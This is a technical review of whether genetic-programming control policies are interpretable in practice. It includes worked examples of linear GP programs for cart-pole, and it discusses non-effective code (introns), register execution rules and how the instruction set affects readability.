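# Are control policies evolved by genetic programming interpretable in practice?

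## What is claimed for evolved control programs

Genetic programming (GP) produces computer programs by artificial evolution. It keeps a population of programs, selects the ones that do a task well, and varies those to make the next population. John Koza set out the method in a 1992 book, and researchers have since used it to produce controllers, which are programs that steer a robot, run part of an industrial plant or move a character in a game. They often call these programs interpretable and present this as an advantage over neural networks, which amount to large arrays of numbers. Whether evolved controllers are interpretable in practice depends on what the final programs look like and what a reader wants to do with them.

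Some evolved policies clearly deserve to be called interpretable. In mountain car, a standard test problem, the engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so the car has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, evolved formulas for this task, and the shortest one that got the car to the top amounts to "push in the direction of the current velocity". This rule is easy to understand, and it works for the same reason that pushing a swing in the direction it is moving makes it go higher.

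Others are harder going. The line below sets one of the three motor commands of the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It comes from Videau and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, and Wilson (2023), in *Evolutionary Methods for Interpretable Control*, reprinted it in a set of workshop slides as an example of GP for explainable control:

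$$a_3 = \sin\big(\sin s_7 - \sin s_8 - s_{10}\,(s_1 - \log(|s_8 s_3| + 0.0001) - 5.86)\big)$$

The symbols $s_1$, $s_3$ and so on are sensor readings. Every step of the calculation is visible, and a reader can work out the result with a pocket calculator. It is much harder to see why the leg should move that way or what it will be doing a second later.

### Policies, and how evolution finds them

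A policy is the rule a controller uses to turn what it observes into an action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes the simple case as $\pi(s) = a$, which means taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy may also give each possible action a probability. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error. At each time step it takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward. The aim is to maximize the total reward over time.

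A policy for a tiny problem can be stored as a table with one row per state. Positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously, so no table can list them all, and practitioners usually approximate the policy with a neural network instead. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Training adjusts the weights until the rewards are high. Nobody writes the rule down, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself. The network that Hein and colleagues trained on mountain car for comparison had two hidden layers of ten units, or about 150 weights, for a rule with two inputs and one output.

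GP searches for the rule as a program. The procedure of Hein and colleagues is a good specimen. It starts from 100 to 1,000 random formulas, which combine the state variables and random constants by means of arithmetic, comparisons, logical "and" and "or", an "if", the absolute value and the S-shaped curve tanh. Each formula then drives a simulated system from a fixed set of starting states $S$, and its fitness is the weighted average of the rewards it collects:

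$$F(\pi) = \sum_{s \in S} w_s \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\, r_k(s, \pi)$$

Here $r_k(s,\pi)$ is the reward at step $k$ of a run that began in $s$, $w_s$ is the weight of that starting state, $T$ is the length of the run, and the discount $\gamma$, a number just below one, makes later rewards count for less. In mountain car the reward is −1 for every step before the car reaches the goal and 0 afterwards, so a formula with higher fitness reaches the goal in fewer steps. The simulator was a neural network that the team had trained on recorded data. They had in mind industrial machinery such as gas and wind turbines, where nobody wants to test a bad controller on real equipment.

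In each selection tournament, the algorithm draws three formulas at random and lets the fittest reproduce. Crossover swaps a branch of one winner with a branch of another. Mutation changes the constants slightly, drawing each new value from a bell curve centred on the old one, with a spread of a tenth of its size. New random formulas make up 30 per cent of each generation, which keeps the population from converging too early on mediocre formulas. A clean-up step simplifies formulas where possible, for example by merging a sum of two constants into one. After 1,000 generations, the algorithm returns the best formula it has found at each level of complexity, so an engineer can choose between a shorter formula and one that performs better.

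That fitness value does not depend on whether a person can follow the formula. In this case, any pressure towards readability comes from the choice of building blocks, the clean-up, and hard limits on depth and complexity.

The formulas above belong to tree-based GP, Koza's original kind, in which a program is a nested expression with the structure of a tree. In linear genetic programming (LGP), a program is a list of instructions that read and write registers, which are numbered memory cells. Some of the instructions may have no effect on the output. Mukhammadnaim (2023), in *Reinforced Linear Genetic Programming*, gives the general form of an instruction as $R[y] \leftarrow R[y]\ \langle op\rangle\ R[x]$, which combines two registers and stores the result in one of them. Crossover swaps stretches of the list between two programs. The controller takes the action whose register holds the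 largest number after the program has run. Cartesian GP lays a program out as nodes on a grid, and each node consists of an operation and the addresses of its inputs. Linear and Cartesian programs both count as graph-based GP because one intermediate result can feed several later steps, whereas a tree has to repeat the sub-expression each time.

### Two meanings of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine learning papers call their models interpretable without defining the word, and asked that any such claim specify a definition. Two of the definitions Lipton offered are still in use. Lipton was writing mainly about models that predict labels from data and left reinforcement learning aside, but control researchers have adopted the terms.

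A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and step through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton noted that this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one answer. The two can differ, since a decision tree with a thousand leaves may put any one case through only ten questions. What counts as "reasonable" is subjective. Lipton thought the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude, which is still a wide range.

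A model is decomposable if a person can state what each of its inputs, constants and calculations means. A question in a medical decision tree, for example, might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The inputs themselves must be meaningful, which rules out models that use heavily processed or anonymous quantities. Lipton also warned against trusting such meanings too far. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

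The mountain car rule is both simulatable and decomposable. The hopper formula is simulatable, since a person with a calculator and enough time could work through it. But it does badly on decomposability, because it is hard to say what the logarithm of a product of two sensor readings stands for.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of supposedly interpretable models, still sorts its candidates by these terms and treats the search for formulas as an attempt to achieve simulatability through short expressions. Neither simulatability nor decomposability has an official test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tests simulatability with its own multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves while one variable moves through an interval. People have to answer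 both sets of questions, so a formula's simulatability score depends on who the readers are and the conditions under which they are tested.

### Inspecting, reading and predicting

Authors who call an evolved policy interpretable may be making any of three claims, and the claims differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that the policy is inspectable, meaning that every step of the computation can be seen, however hard it is to follow. An evolved program is inspectable by construction, and the only evidence needed is the program itself and a definition of its operations. *Analyzing Interpretable Visual Control Policy Search and Synthesis* (Berghegger, De La Torre et al., 2026) describes the code of programs evolved to play Atari games as "fully observable and inherently interpretable". "Fully observable" is a safe description, but "inherently interpretable" is a further claim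 that does not follow from it. The same team's entry in a competition for human-competitive results adds that, given expert knowledge, one could fully explain the agent's behaviour, which is a prediction about what an expert could do.

A stronger claim is that people can read the program and work out what it computes in reasonable time. Testing this would require timing readers who did not build the system as they answer questions with right and wrong answers. Most papers offer less direct evidence. Some use program length as a proxy for human understanding, which requires separate evidence that the two are related. An explanation by the authors shows that at least one expert with no deadline produced an account of the program, but not how other readers would do or whether the authors chose their most readable program. *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*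 (Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson, 2024) provides both kinds of evidence. Across eight simulated robot tasks, linear and Cartesian GP tended to produce small graphs, and the authors could explain the policies by examining them.

The strongest claim is that reading the program lets people predict what the controller will do, check it for faults or correct it. A test of this claim has to involve behaviour. Researchers could show people the program and ask what it will do in states they have not seen, plant a fault and count how many find it, or let them edit a line and run the result. A comparison group that had only watched the controller run would show how much reading the program helped.

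A control policy is harder to interpret than a model that predicts from data, because the policy acts repeatedly on a system that its own actions have changed. A reader can immediately work out the next push from the mountain car rule, but not how many swings the car will need, because that depends on the shape of the hill, which is not in the rule. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, suggest that a key difference from ordinary machine learning may be that an operator might have to read the policy many times during a single run.

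*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) gives a small example of successfully checking a policy by reading it. The policy is a Python function for a metal-rolling process, produced by a search built around a language model rather than by GP. Reading the code shows that its branch for "conservative" reductions in thickness never runs, because an earlier line already returns an answer in every case where the branch would apply. An expert can also compare each decision with metallurgical principles and change a threshold before the policy goes into use. But the paper concedes that reading does not scale, because one search produces dozens of candidates, each with practically endless combinations of inputs. The researchers therefore added an automated audit.

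Many descriptions of evolved policies do not separate the three claims. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), which uses a language model to supply the variations, makes all three in one sentence, promising "compact, human-readable control policies" that people can inspect, modify and formally verify. In formal verification, software can prove that a program meets a stated condition without anyone having to understand the program. Researchers also verify neural networks. Kohler and colleagues verified small ones and found that the time required rose steeply with network size.

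Other papers make the claim with varying degrees of caution. *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) describes GP models as interpretable "at least potentially". Videau and colleagues call their controllers "much more understandable" than those produced by deep reinforcement learning, and orders of magnitude lighter. Mukhammadnaim considers the linear representation easy for humans to digest but, unusually, says that tree-based programs are not. The experiments in that thesis compare scores on cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and mountain car, but do not have anyone read the programs.

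### The argument from understandable parts

The best argument for evolved programs starts from a weakness of neural network controllers, which people can understand only through an explanation added afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that such explanations cannot be fully trusted. The explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original. Since it is not, it misdescribes the original in some cases, and the user does not know which.

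Matching a model's outputs is not enough to explain how it works either. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the available data, an imitation could reproduce the predictions quite accurately from race, and a defendant who was given it as an explanation would be misled about how the model works. A model that people can understand directly serves as its own faithful explanation.

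GP authors apply this to control. Wilson cites Rudin's point that attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network responds to, show what information the network uses but not how it uses it. Evolution, by contrast, can optimise policies that are "interpretable by design". Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* that a search can ensure its model is interpretable by building it from intrinsically interpretable components. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) find programs for game characters by systematic enumeration, with help from a coding agent. They point out that a game designer cannot easily find out why a neural policy did something, or change one local rule in it.

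Using a program as the policy does not always reduce performance. Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful inputs. Results for control are mixed. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Vacher and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results on eight simulated robots, in which linear and Cartesian GP matched or outperformed deep reinforcement learning when the robot had three or fewer actions to set, but did worse when it had more.

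Rudin makes a strong argument against relying on explanations of black boxes. It gives less support to any particular evolved program, because it assumes that an interpretable model is already available. Rudin also sets a demanding standard for interpretability. There is no all-purpose definition, but an interpretable model is usually one whose form has been constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. Rudin adds that sparsity often helps, because people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. The hopper line near the start of this section has twelve operations on five variables and two constants, and it is one of three outputs.

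### Why the form of a policy guarantees nothing

Saulières calls a policy inherently understandable when it is "interpretable by its form", and puts 54 works in this category, including four whose policies are equations and three whose policies are programs. Critics object to inferring from a policy's form that it is understandable. In Lipton's view, no class of model is intrinsically interpretable, not even linear formulas, rules or trees. A deep enough decision tree, or an unwieldy enough list of rules, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

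Understandable parts are not enough to make an evolved policy interpretable. Addition, multiplication and tanh are all understandable, and a common neural network is built entirely from them. Hein and colleagues included all three in their function set and calculated that their mountain car network, rewritten as one of their formulas, would have a complexity score of 1581. (The score counts the parts of a formula and gives more weight to harder operations.) Their search allowed a maximum score of 100. The language in which they evolved interpretable policies could therefore also express the network they called non-interpretable, and only the limits on size excluded it.

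Kohler and colleagues made the same point on a larger scale. They translated linear policies, decision trees and small neural networks into plain Python, with every operation written out one after another, a step they call unfolding. No class of policy was best on every task when compared in this form. A small network gave the best balance of performance and simplicity on a simulated moon landing, while a tree did so in the video game Pong. Simplicity was measured automatically, by program size and running time, so the results don't directly show how well people understand the programs. They do show that a policy isn't interpretable just because it is a program. Kohler and colleagues also criticise work that calls a policy interpretable because it is a tree, without evaluating whether it is.

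A defender of GP can accept nearly all of this. GP lets the user choose the operations, name the inputs and cap the program's length, and it often finds something good within the cap, as the small graphs of Nadizar and colleagues suggest. The claim of interpretability then applies to particular programs evolved under particular limits, and somebody has to check it each time. Zhou and colleagues place interpretability on a spectrum and accept that a model can become hard to interpret just because it is large. They add that every problem requires some minimum complexity for a given standard of performance, and no search method can avoid that. If hopping well takes thirty operations, a program capped at ten will be readable but will make the robot hop badly.

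Evolution does not reliably stop at that minimum. Many kinds of GP are prone to bloat, growth in program size without a matching gain in performance. Gumin and colleagues observe that bloated programs are harder to read and edit, which undermines a main reason for wanting programs. Some GP researchers have concluded that their formulas need explaining. *EvoSpeak* (2025), on evolved rules for scheduling jobs, describes such expressions as often complex and hard for practitioners to interpret, and uses a language model to translate them into ordinary prose. Rudin's objection applies to this after-the-fact explanation as it would to one of a neural network, because the prose may not match what the formula computes. A reader can check the prose against the formula if the formula is short enough to read.

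## How a linear genetic program runs, and which of its lines matter

Evolved linear programs usually contain lines that have no effect on what the controller does, so understanding such a program requires picking out the lines that matter. Which lines matter depends partly on facts that are not in the listing, such as the registers' initial values. An invented seven-line program for balancing a pole shows why.

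### Running the program

In the cart-pole task, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller must keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right at every time step. The controller receives the cart's position $x$ and velocity $v$, and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$. All four are positive towards the right. The example has the same register layout as Mukhammadnaim's cart-pole programs, with R0 for "left", R1 for "right" and R2 for intermediate results.

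Each instruction has the form $R[y] \leftarrow R[y]\ \langle op\rangle\ R[x]$. The result replaces the old value of register $y$. The other value, $R[x]$, comes either from a register or from one of the inputs, and a flag in the instruction settles which. Mukhammadnaim allows four operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by two. (Dividing only by a fixed number rules out division by zero, which could crash the system.) Suppose that all three registers go back to 0 before each time step. The program then runs like this:

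| Line | Instruction | Value after this line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R2 ← R2 + θ | R2 = θ |
| 2 | R0 ← R0 × x | R0 = 0 |
| 3 | R2 ← R2 + ω | R2 = θ + ω |
| 4 | R1 ← R1 + R2 | R1 = θ + ω |
| 5 | R2 ← R2 − v | R2 = θ + ω − v |
| 6 | R1 ← R1 ÷ 2 | R1 = (θ + ω)/2 |
| 7 | R2 ← R2 × R2 | R2 = (θ + ω − v)² |

At the end, the controller pushes right if R1 is larger than R0, and left otherwise. R2 does not stand for an action, so its final value does not affect the choice.

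Many LGP systems have more flexible instructions. Brameier's dissertation, *On Linear Genetic Programming* (2004), uses instructions that read two registers and write to a third, such as $r_i := r_j + r_k$, because they allow shorter programs. Brameier's programs can also contain an "if", which skips the next operation when its condition is false.

A reader can turn a listing into an ordinary formula by substitution, as in the right-hand column of the table. This works well for seven short lines, but the formula for a longer program can become very long because, like a tree, it has to repeat every shared result. In the worst case that Brameier describes, where every line combines the only register with itself, a program of $n$ lines expands into a formula with $2^n - 1$ operations, so ten lines would become 1,023 operations. The listing is therefore sometimes easier to read, even though a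 formula looks more familiar.

### Deleting lines by tracing backwards

Line 7 squares R2, and nothing reads R2 afterwards. Brameier calls a line like this a structural intron: it writes to a register whose value can no longer reach the output. ("Intron" is a term from genetics for a stretch of a gene that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein.) Finding all such lines takes a single pass through the program from bottom to top:

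1. Make a list of needed registers. To begin with, it contains only the output registers.
2. Go to the last line. If it writes to a needed register, keep the line, cross that register off the list, and add every register that the line reads.
3. If it writes to any other register, delete it.
4. Move up one line and repeat until you reach the top.

For the cart-pole program, the list starts as R0 and R1. Line 7 writes to R2, which is not on the list, so the pass deletes it. Line 6 writes to R1, so it stays, and because it also reads R1, the list doesn't change. Line 5 writes to R2, which is still not on the list, so the pass deletes it. Line 4 adds R2 to R1, so it stays and R2 joins the list. All three registers are needed from there up, so lines 3, 2 and 1 stay. The deleted lines, 5 and 7, contained the program's only use of the cart's velocity.

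Conditions need one extra rule. When a line that stays follows an "if", the "if" stays too. The register that the line writes to also remains on the list, because the program may skip the line and leave the earlier value in place. One of Brameier's examples begins by setting r0 to r5 + 71 and ends by setting r0 to sin(r7). The first line would be useless if the last one always ran, but the last one runs only when r1 is no larger than r6, so both stay.

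The pass takes time proportional to the program's length, and Brameier estimates that it takes about as long as running the program once on one test case. This is fast enough that Brameier's system also applies it during evolution. The system strips a copy of each program and measures fitness with that copy, while the full version stays in the population.

Tree-based GP has no structural introns because every branch of a tree feeds into the result at the root. A tree can still contain useless parts, such as a branch multiplied by zero, but finding them requires looking at what the operations do.

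### Deleting lines by thinking about values

Five lines of the cart-pole program are left, and two of them still make no difference to the action. Line 2 multiplies R0 by the cart's position, but R0 is 0 at that point, so it stays 0 wherever the cart is. Line 6 halves R1. Half of a positive number is still positive and half of a negative number is still negative, so halving R1 cannot change whether it is larger than 0, which is the value in R0. That leaves three lines:

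- R2 ← R2 + θ
- R2 ← R2 + ω
- R1 ← R1 + R2

The controller pushes right when $\theta + \omega$ is positive and left otherwise. With the angle in radians and the angular velocity in radians per second, $\theta + \omega$ is the angle the pole would reach in one second if it kept turning at its present rate. The controller therefore pushes the cart towards the side where the pole would be by then.

Brameier calls a useless line that writes to a needed register a semantic intron. Line 2 fits this definition exactly. Line 6 differs slightly because it changes the number in an output register. It is useless only because R0 is 0 and the controller's output depends only on which register is larger. If R0 held 0.02 and R1 held 0.03, halving R1 would turn a push to the right into a push to the left.

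The backward pass is mechanical because it uses only register names, so it would delete lines 5 and 7 whatever operations they contained. To delete lines 2 and 6, the reader had to know that R0 starts at 0, that zero times anything is zero, that halving preserves the sign, and how the controller chooses between the registers. No algorithm can find all such useless lines in every possible program. If one could, it could also decide whether any two programs are equivalent, and therefore whether an arbitrary program ever stops running, which Turing proved impossible.

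The seven-line program has no loops, so it always stops. Brameier thinks it is possible, at least in theory, to find every semantic intron in such programs. Finding them may still take far too long. Reducing an expression to its shortest equivalent is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can ever be true, because a formula that can never be true has "false" as its shortest form. No known method can decide this quickly for every formula.

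As a practical alternative, Brameier gives a second algorithm that deletes a line, runs the program again on the test cases, and puts the line back if the fitness has changed. It would find lines 2 and 6 without using rules of arithmetic. But it tries one line at a time, so it misses lines that can be removed only together, such as one that adds 1 to a value and another that subtracts it. Testing every combination of lines would find these, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the program.

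The other weakness, which matters more for control, is that the test shows only that a line had no effect on the cases tried. Brameier therefore defines a non-effective instruction in two ways, one for all possible inputs and one for only the test cases, and warns that a line that is non-effective only on the test cases may have an effect on new data. Suppose a cart-pole program has a line that turns the cart around near the end of the track. If the cart stayed near the middle in every test run, delete-and-retest would remove that line, and a reader of the shortened program would not know it had been there.

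Evolved programs contain both kinds of useless code in practice. *Neurogenetic Programming Framework for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the generated programs often had sections that could never run, and others that changed the program's state and then completely reversed the change. The search therefore includes an extra operator that removes dead code from successful programs.

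### When registers keep their values

So far, all registers have been reset to 0 before each time step. A system can instead keep their values from one run of the program to the next. Brameier normally resets the registers that hold intermediate results, but notes that initializing them only once can help in tasks like time-series prediction, where the cases come in a fixed order, because information can then pass between runs. Time steps in control also come in a fixed order. A controller that stores the cart's last position, for instance, can calculate the cart's speed without a speed sensor.

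If the registers keep their values between time steps, the seven-line program becomes a different controller. Suppose that at the first time step $\theta = 0.05$, $\omega = -0.02$ and $v = 0.3$. R1 ends at 0.015, so the controller pushes right. R2 ends at $(0.05 - 0.02 - 0.3)^2 = 0.0729$, which has no effect on this action.

At the second step, $\theta = -0.02$ and $\omega = -0.03$, so the pole is now leaning left and still turning left. If the registers were reset to 0, R1 becomes $-0.05/2 = -0.025$ and the controller pushes left. If they kept their values, lines 1 and 3 lower R2 from 0.0729 to 0.0229, line 4 adds this to the 0.015 already in R1, and line 6 halves the sum. R1 is then about 0.019 and the controller pushes right, even though the listing and the sensor readings are the same as in the first case.

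Six of the seven lines now matter. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the values of R1 and R2 at the end of step $t$, the program computes

$$a_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \theta_t + \omega_t), \qquad b_t = (b_{t-1} + \theta_t + \omega_t - v_t)^2$$

and pushes right when $a_t$ is positive. Lines 5 and 7, which the backward pass deleted, produce $b_t$, and the action at the next step depends on it. Without these two lines, the controller in the example would push left at the second step. Line 6 now makes the influence of earlier steps fade, because it halves the old value of R1 each time. Only line 2 is still useless, since R0 starts at 0 and no other line ever changes it.

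Delete-and-retest could easily misclassify line 6 as having no effect. The controller pushes right in both steps above, with or without this line. But if the second readings had been $\theta = -0.05$ and $\omega = -0.043$, the controller would push left with line 6 and right without it.

The backward pass also works when registers keep their values between time steps, provided it starts from the right list of needed registers. Brameier presents the pass for programs without loops, but a program that runs at every time step with the same registers is in effect inside a loop. Any register that the program reads before overwriting therefore also counts as needed at the end of the listing. Here that applies to all three registers, so the pass keeps all seven lines, and the reader has to work out that line 2 does nothing.

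The two-register instruction form makes this problem worse. Every instruction of the form $R[y] \leftarrow R[y]\ \langle op\rangle\ R[x]$ uses the old value of the register it writes to, so a leftover value disappears only by accident, for example when the program multiplies it by zero. In Brameier's three-register form, a program could begin with $r_2 := \theta + \omega$, which would overwrite whatever $r_2$ held before. It would then no longer matter whether the system resets $r_2$.

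Starting values can change the meaning of a listing even when the system resets the registers every time. In Brameier's system, registers that do not hold an input normally start at 1. Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, describe another common choice, which is to fill the registers with the inputs in turn. Under these rules, the seven lines give four different controllers:

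| Registers before each time step | The controller pushes right when | Lines that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| All reset to 0 | θ + ω > 0 | 2, 5, 6, 7 |
| All reset to 1 | 1 + (θ + ω)/2 > x | 5, 7 |
| Reset to x, v and θ | (v + 2θ + ω)/2 > x² | 5, 7 |
| Kept, after starting at 0 | R1 + R2 + θ + ω > 0, with R1 and R2 left over from the last step | 2 |

The second controller cannot balance the pole. When the cart is near the middle of the track and the pole is nearly upright, the controller pushes right whichever way the pole is leaning.

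The choice of output register matters as much. *A Probabilistic Linear Genetic Programming with Stochastic Context-Free Grammar* (2017) gives a four-line program that computes $x^2 + x$ and leaves the result in r[4]. Its third line, r[0] = r[2] + 3, is non-effective because nothing uses r[0] afterwards. If the output were read from r[0], Brameier's standard output register, the third line would give the answer, $x^2 + 3$, and the fourth line would be non-effective.

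Papers do not always make these rules easy to find. Mukhammadnaim's pseudocode for scoring a controller runs the program, takes the action with the largest register, advances the simulation and adds up the reward. It has no separate step for resetting the registers, although the step that executes the program might reset them internally. The cart-pole settings also scale the inputs by a factor of about 92. If the registers are reset, this scaling makes no difference to the seven-line program, because multiplying $\theta + \omega$ by 92 does not change its sign. But line 7 squares its value, so if the registers are kept, the leftover in R2 after the first step would be about 618 instead of 0.07, and the controller would go on pushing right for some time whatever the pole did.

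A reader cannot tell what a controller will do from its program listing alone. They also need the execution rules, which specify what the registers contain at the start, whether they keep their values, how the system scales the inputs, and which registers decide the action.

### How much of an evolved program has no effect

Brameier measured the share of structural introns in many experiments. The largest of these used six medical diagnosis tasks, such as classifying breast tumours as benign or malignant. Each task had 30 runs, with programs of up to 256 lines and a register for every input. On average, between 65.5 and 90.8 per cent of the lines had no effect, depending on the task. Other experiments used small artificial problems in which a program had to approximate a function or separate classes of points. There the share depended heavily on how evolution changed the programs:

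| Problems | How evolution changed the programs | Lines with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six medical tasks | Crossover and mutation | 66–91% |
| Two artificial problems | Mostly crossover | 45–63% |
| Four artificial problems | Random changes to single lines | 50–59% |
| The same four | Changes to single lines, aimed at the effective code | 7–20% |

These figures are averages over all the programs in a run, including the many that evolution discarded, so a final program may differ from them. They also leave out semantic introns, which the backward pass does not detect. In the seven-line program with reset registers, for example, this method would count two useless lines when there are actually four.

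None of these tasks involves control, which may matter because the share of useless lines rises with the number of registers. The three medical tasks with the most inputs, and so the most registers, also had the most useless code. Brameier tested this by varying the number of extra registers on one of the artificial problems, which had two inputs. The share of lines with no effect was 44 per cent with no extra registers and 94 per cent with 128. When there are many registers, a random line will probably write to one that nothing reads afterwards. If there is only one register, structural introns cannot occur. But programs with too few registers overwrite values they still need, so removing registers until the useless code disappears is not a good solution. On the two-input problem, the error was lowest with eight extra registers, when about half of the lines had no effect.

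According to a rough formula from Huang and colleagues, a program with $n$ lines and $\gamma$ registers, of which $\gamma_{\text{out}}$ are outputs, can contain about $(\gamma - \gamma_{\text{out}})\,n/\gamma$ introns. The formula gives 2.3 for the seven-line program, in which the backward pass found two. Mukhammadnaim's cart-pole programs have the same three registers and at most 23 lines, so the formula gives about eight useless lines for the longest. A small controller may therefore contain much less useless code than Brameier's medical programs. A count from real controllers would be better evidence than this estimate.

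Useless lines also occur in LGP for physical systems. *Drag reduction of a car model by linear genetic programming control* (2016) explains the method with a program whose output is $\exp(4s_1)$, where $s_1$ is a sensor signal. One of its lines, $r_3 := r_3/r_4$, can be removed without changing this output. The paper describes such lines as an advantage for the search and lists this among its reasons for preferring LGP to tree-based GP. It also describes linear instructions as simpler to read than trees when a controller has several inputs and outputs.

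Because so much of a program may do nothing, two reported program sizes are comparable only if both count the same kinds of lines. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolically Regressing Fish Biomass Spectral Data*, count only effective instructions. Their programs estimate the composition of fish meat from laser measurements. During evolution, the programs grew from about 5 effective instructions to about 30, with a limit of 50 lines in total.

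### Why evolution keeps useless lines

Fitness depends on what a program does, so a line that has no effect does not reduce the program's chance of being selected. Useless lines can therefore survive, but this does not explain why they so often make up half of a program or more.

One explanation for the lines that do nothing is that they protect the useful ones. Crossover usually makes a program worse. If most of the program's lines do nothing, the stretch that crossover replaces will contain few lines that matter, and the offspring is more likely to work as well as its parent. Programs with many lines that do nothing therefore leave more surviving descendants, which inherit those lines.

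Brameier's experiments with empty instructions support this explanation. These are dummy lines that do nothing and that no later change can make effective. When Brameier filled up the initial programs with them, the average number of effective lines fell from 67 to 30 on one artificial problem and from 102 to 54 on another. The error also fell, by almost two thirds on the first problem and almost a third on the second. The dummy lines seem to have protected the useful code in place of the programs' own useless code, and less of that code accumulated.

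Evolution can also build new code in useless lines without testing every intermediate version. A single mutation can then connect such a line to the output. In the seven-line program with reset registers, line 5 subtracts the cart's velocity, $v$, from R2 and has no effect. If a mutation changed line 6 from R1 ← R1 ÷ 2 to R1 ← R1 + R2, line 5 would become effective, and the controller would start responding to velocity, pushing right when $2(\theta + \omega)$ is greater than $v$.

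Another explanation is that long programs outnumber short ones. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* points out that any given behaviour has a shortest program but no longest one, because one can always add another useless line. A search that moves at random among equally good programs will therefore tend to drift towards longer ones. Brameier thinks this explanation is incomplete, because how far programs drift depends on how evolution changes them. When mutations altered one line at a time and the search rejected every change that left fitness the same, the programs did not necessarily grow at all.

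Deleting useless lines during evolution has had mixed results. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites an earlier observation that pruning in every generation makes GP perform significantly worse. When Brameier removed all structural introns after each crossover, the effective part of the programs grew faster. Brameier attributes this to semantic introns, which the programs developed in place of the structural ones they had lost. This is worse for a reader, because a simple algorithm removes structural introns but nothing reliably removes semantic ones. When mutations were aimed at the effective code, however, removing all structural introns made little difference to the error.

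Once evolution is over, deleting structural introns from the final program does no harm and leaves the controller's behaviour unchanged, provided that the pass allows for any registers that keep their values. The remaining program can still be long. In the runs that gave the lowest errors after a fixed number of generations, Brameier aimed mutations at the effective code and retried those that made a program worse, so that more of them left fitness unchanged. On the four artificial problems, these programs averaged 37 to 110 effective lines, compared with 24 to 71 without retries. The retries required extra fitness tests, and the advantage in error shrank or disappeared when Brameier allowed both methods the same number of tests. Brameier links this kind of mutation to the growth of semantic introns, so some of the extra lines were probably useless too, but a reader would have to reason about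 their values to identify them.

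## How the instruction set affects what a reader must work out

Once the useless lines are removed, how easy an evolved program is to follow depends on the operations it uses. A larger instruction set makes programs shorter, but a reader needs to know more to follow each line.

### Few operations, many lines

Mukhammadnaim's programs have only +, −, × and division by two, and no numerical constants. Suppose a controller needs 0.75 times the cart's position, $x$. If the registers start at 0, these five lines will produce it:

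| Line | Instruction | Value after this line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 ← R1 + x | R1 = x |
| 2 | R1 ← R1 ÷ 2 | R1 = x/2 |
| 3 | R2 ← R2 + R1 | R2 = x/2 |
| 4 | R2 ← R2 ÷ 2 | R2 = x/4 |
| 5 | R1 ← R1 + R2 | R1 = 0.75x |

In a language with constants, a single multiplication, R1 ← 0.75 × $x$, would replace all five lines. A four-line version also works: it adds $x$, halves the result, adds $x$ again and halves again. Neither of these longer listings contains 0.75, and a reader would have to work through both to see that they compute the same thing.

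Multiplying by less convenient numbers takes more lines. No program in this language can multiply $x$ by exactly 0.7, because halving only produces fractions whose denominator is a power of two. Adding and halving in the same way takes ten lines to reach a multiplier of 0.703, and Mukhammadnaim's cart-pole programs have at most 23 lines.

Thresholds are even harder to work out. An engineer might write "push right if the angle θ is greater than 1/8". When every register starts at 0, this language cannot produce the constant 1/8. A program can get the same effect by putting θ³ in R1 and θ²/8 in R0, since the first is larger exactly when θ is greater than 1/8. This takes seven lines, and few readers would recognise it as a threshold.

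At the other extreme, *xMLC* (Cornejo Maceda, Lusseyran and Noack, 2022) presents an LGP toolkit for controlling air and water flows. Its larger function set adds the exponential, tanh, sine, cosine and logarithm to the four arithmetic operations. Cornejo Maceda and colleagues point out that, with enough instructions, arithmetic alone could imitate any of these functions by building up its Taylor series, a sum of powers that gets closer to the function with every term. The output $\exp(4s_1)$, an example from *Drag reduction of a car model by linear genetic programming control*, takes two lines with an exponential and a constant. Without the exponential, about ten lines of arithmetic would come within 0.01 of it, as long as $4s_1$ stays between −1 and 1. The two-line version is much easier to understand for anyone who knows what an exponential is. Some complexity scores reflect this trade-off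 by weighting harder operations more heavily.

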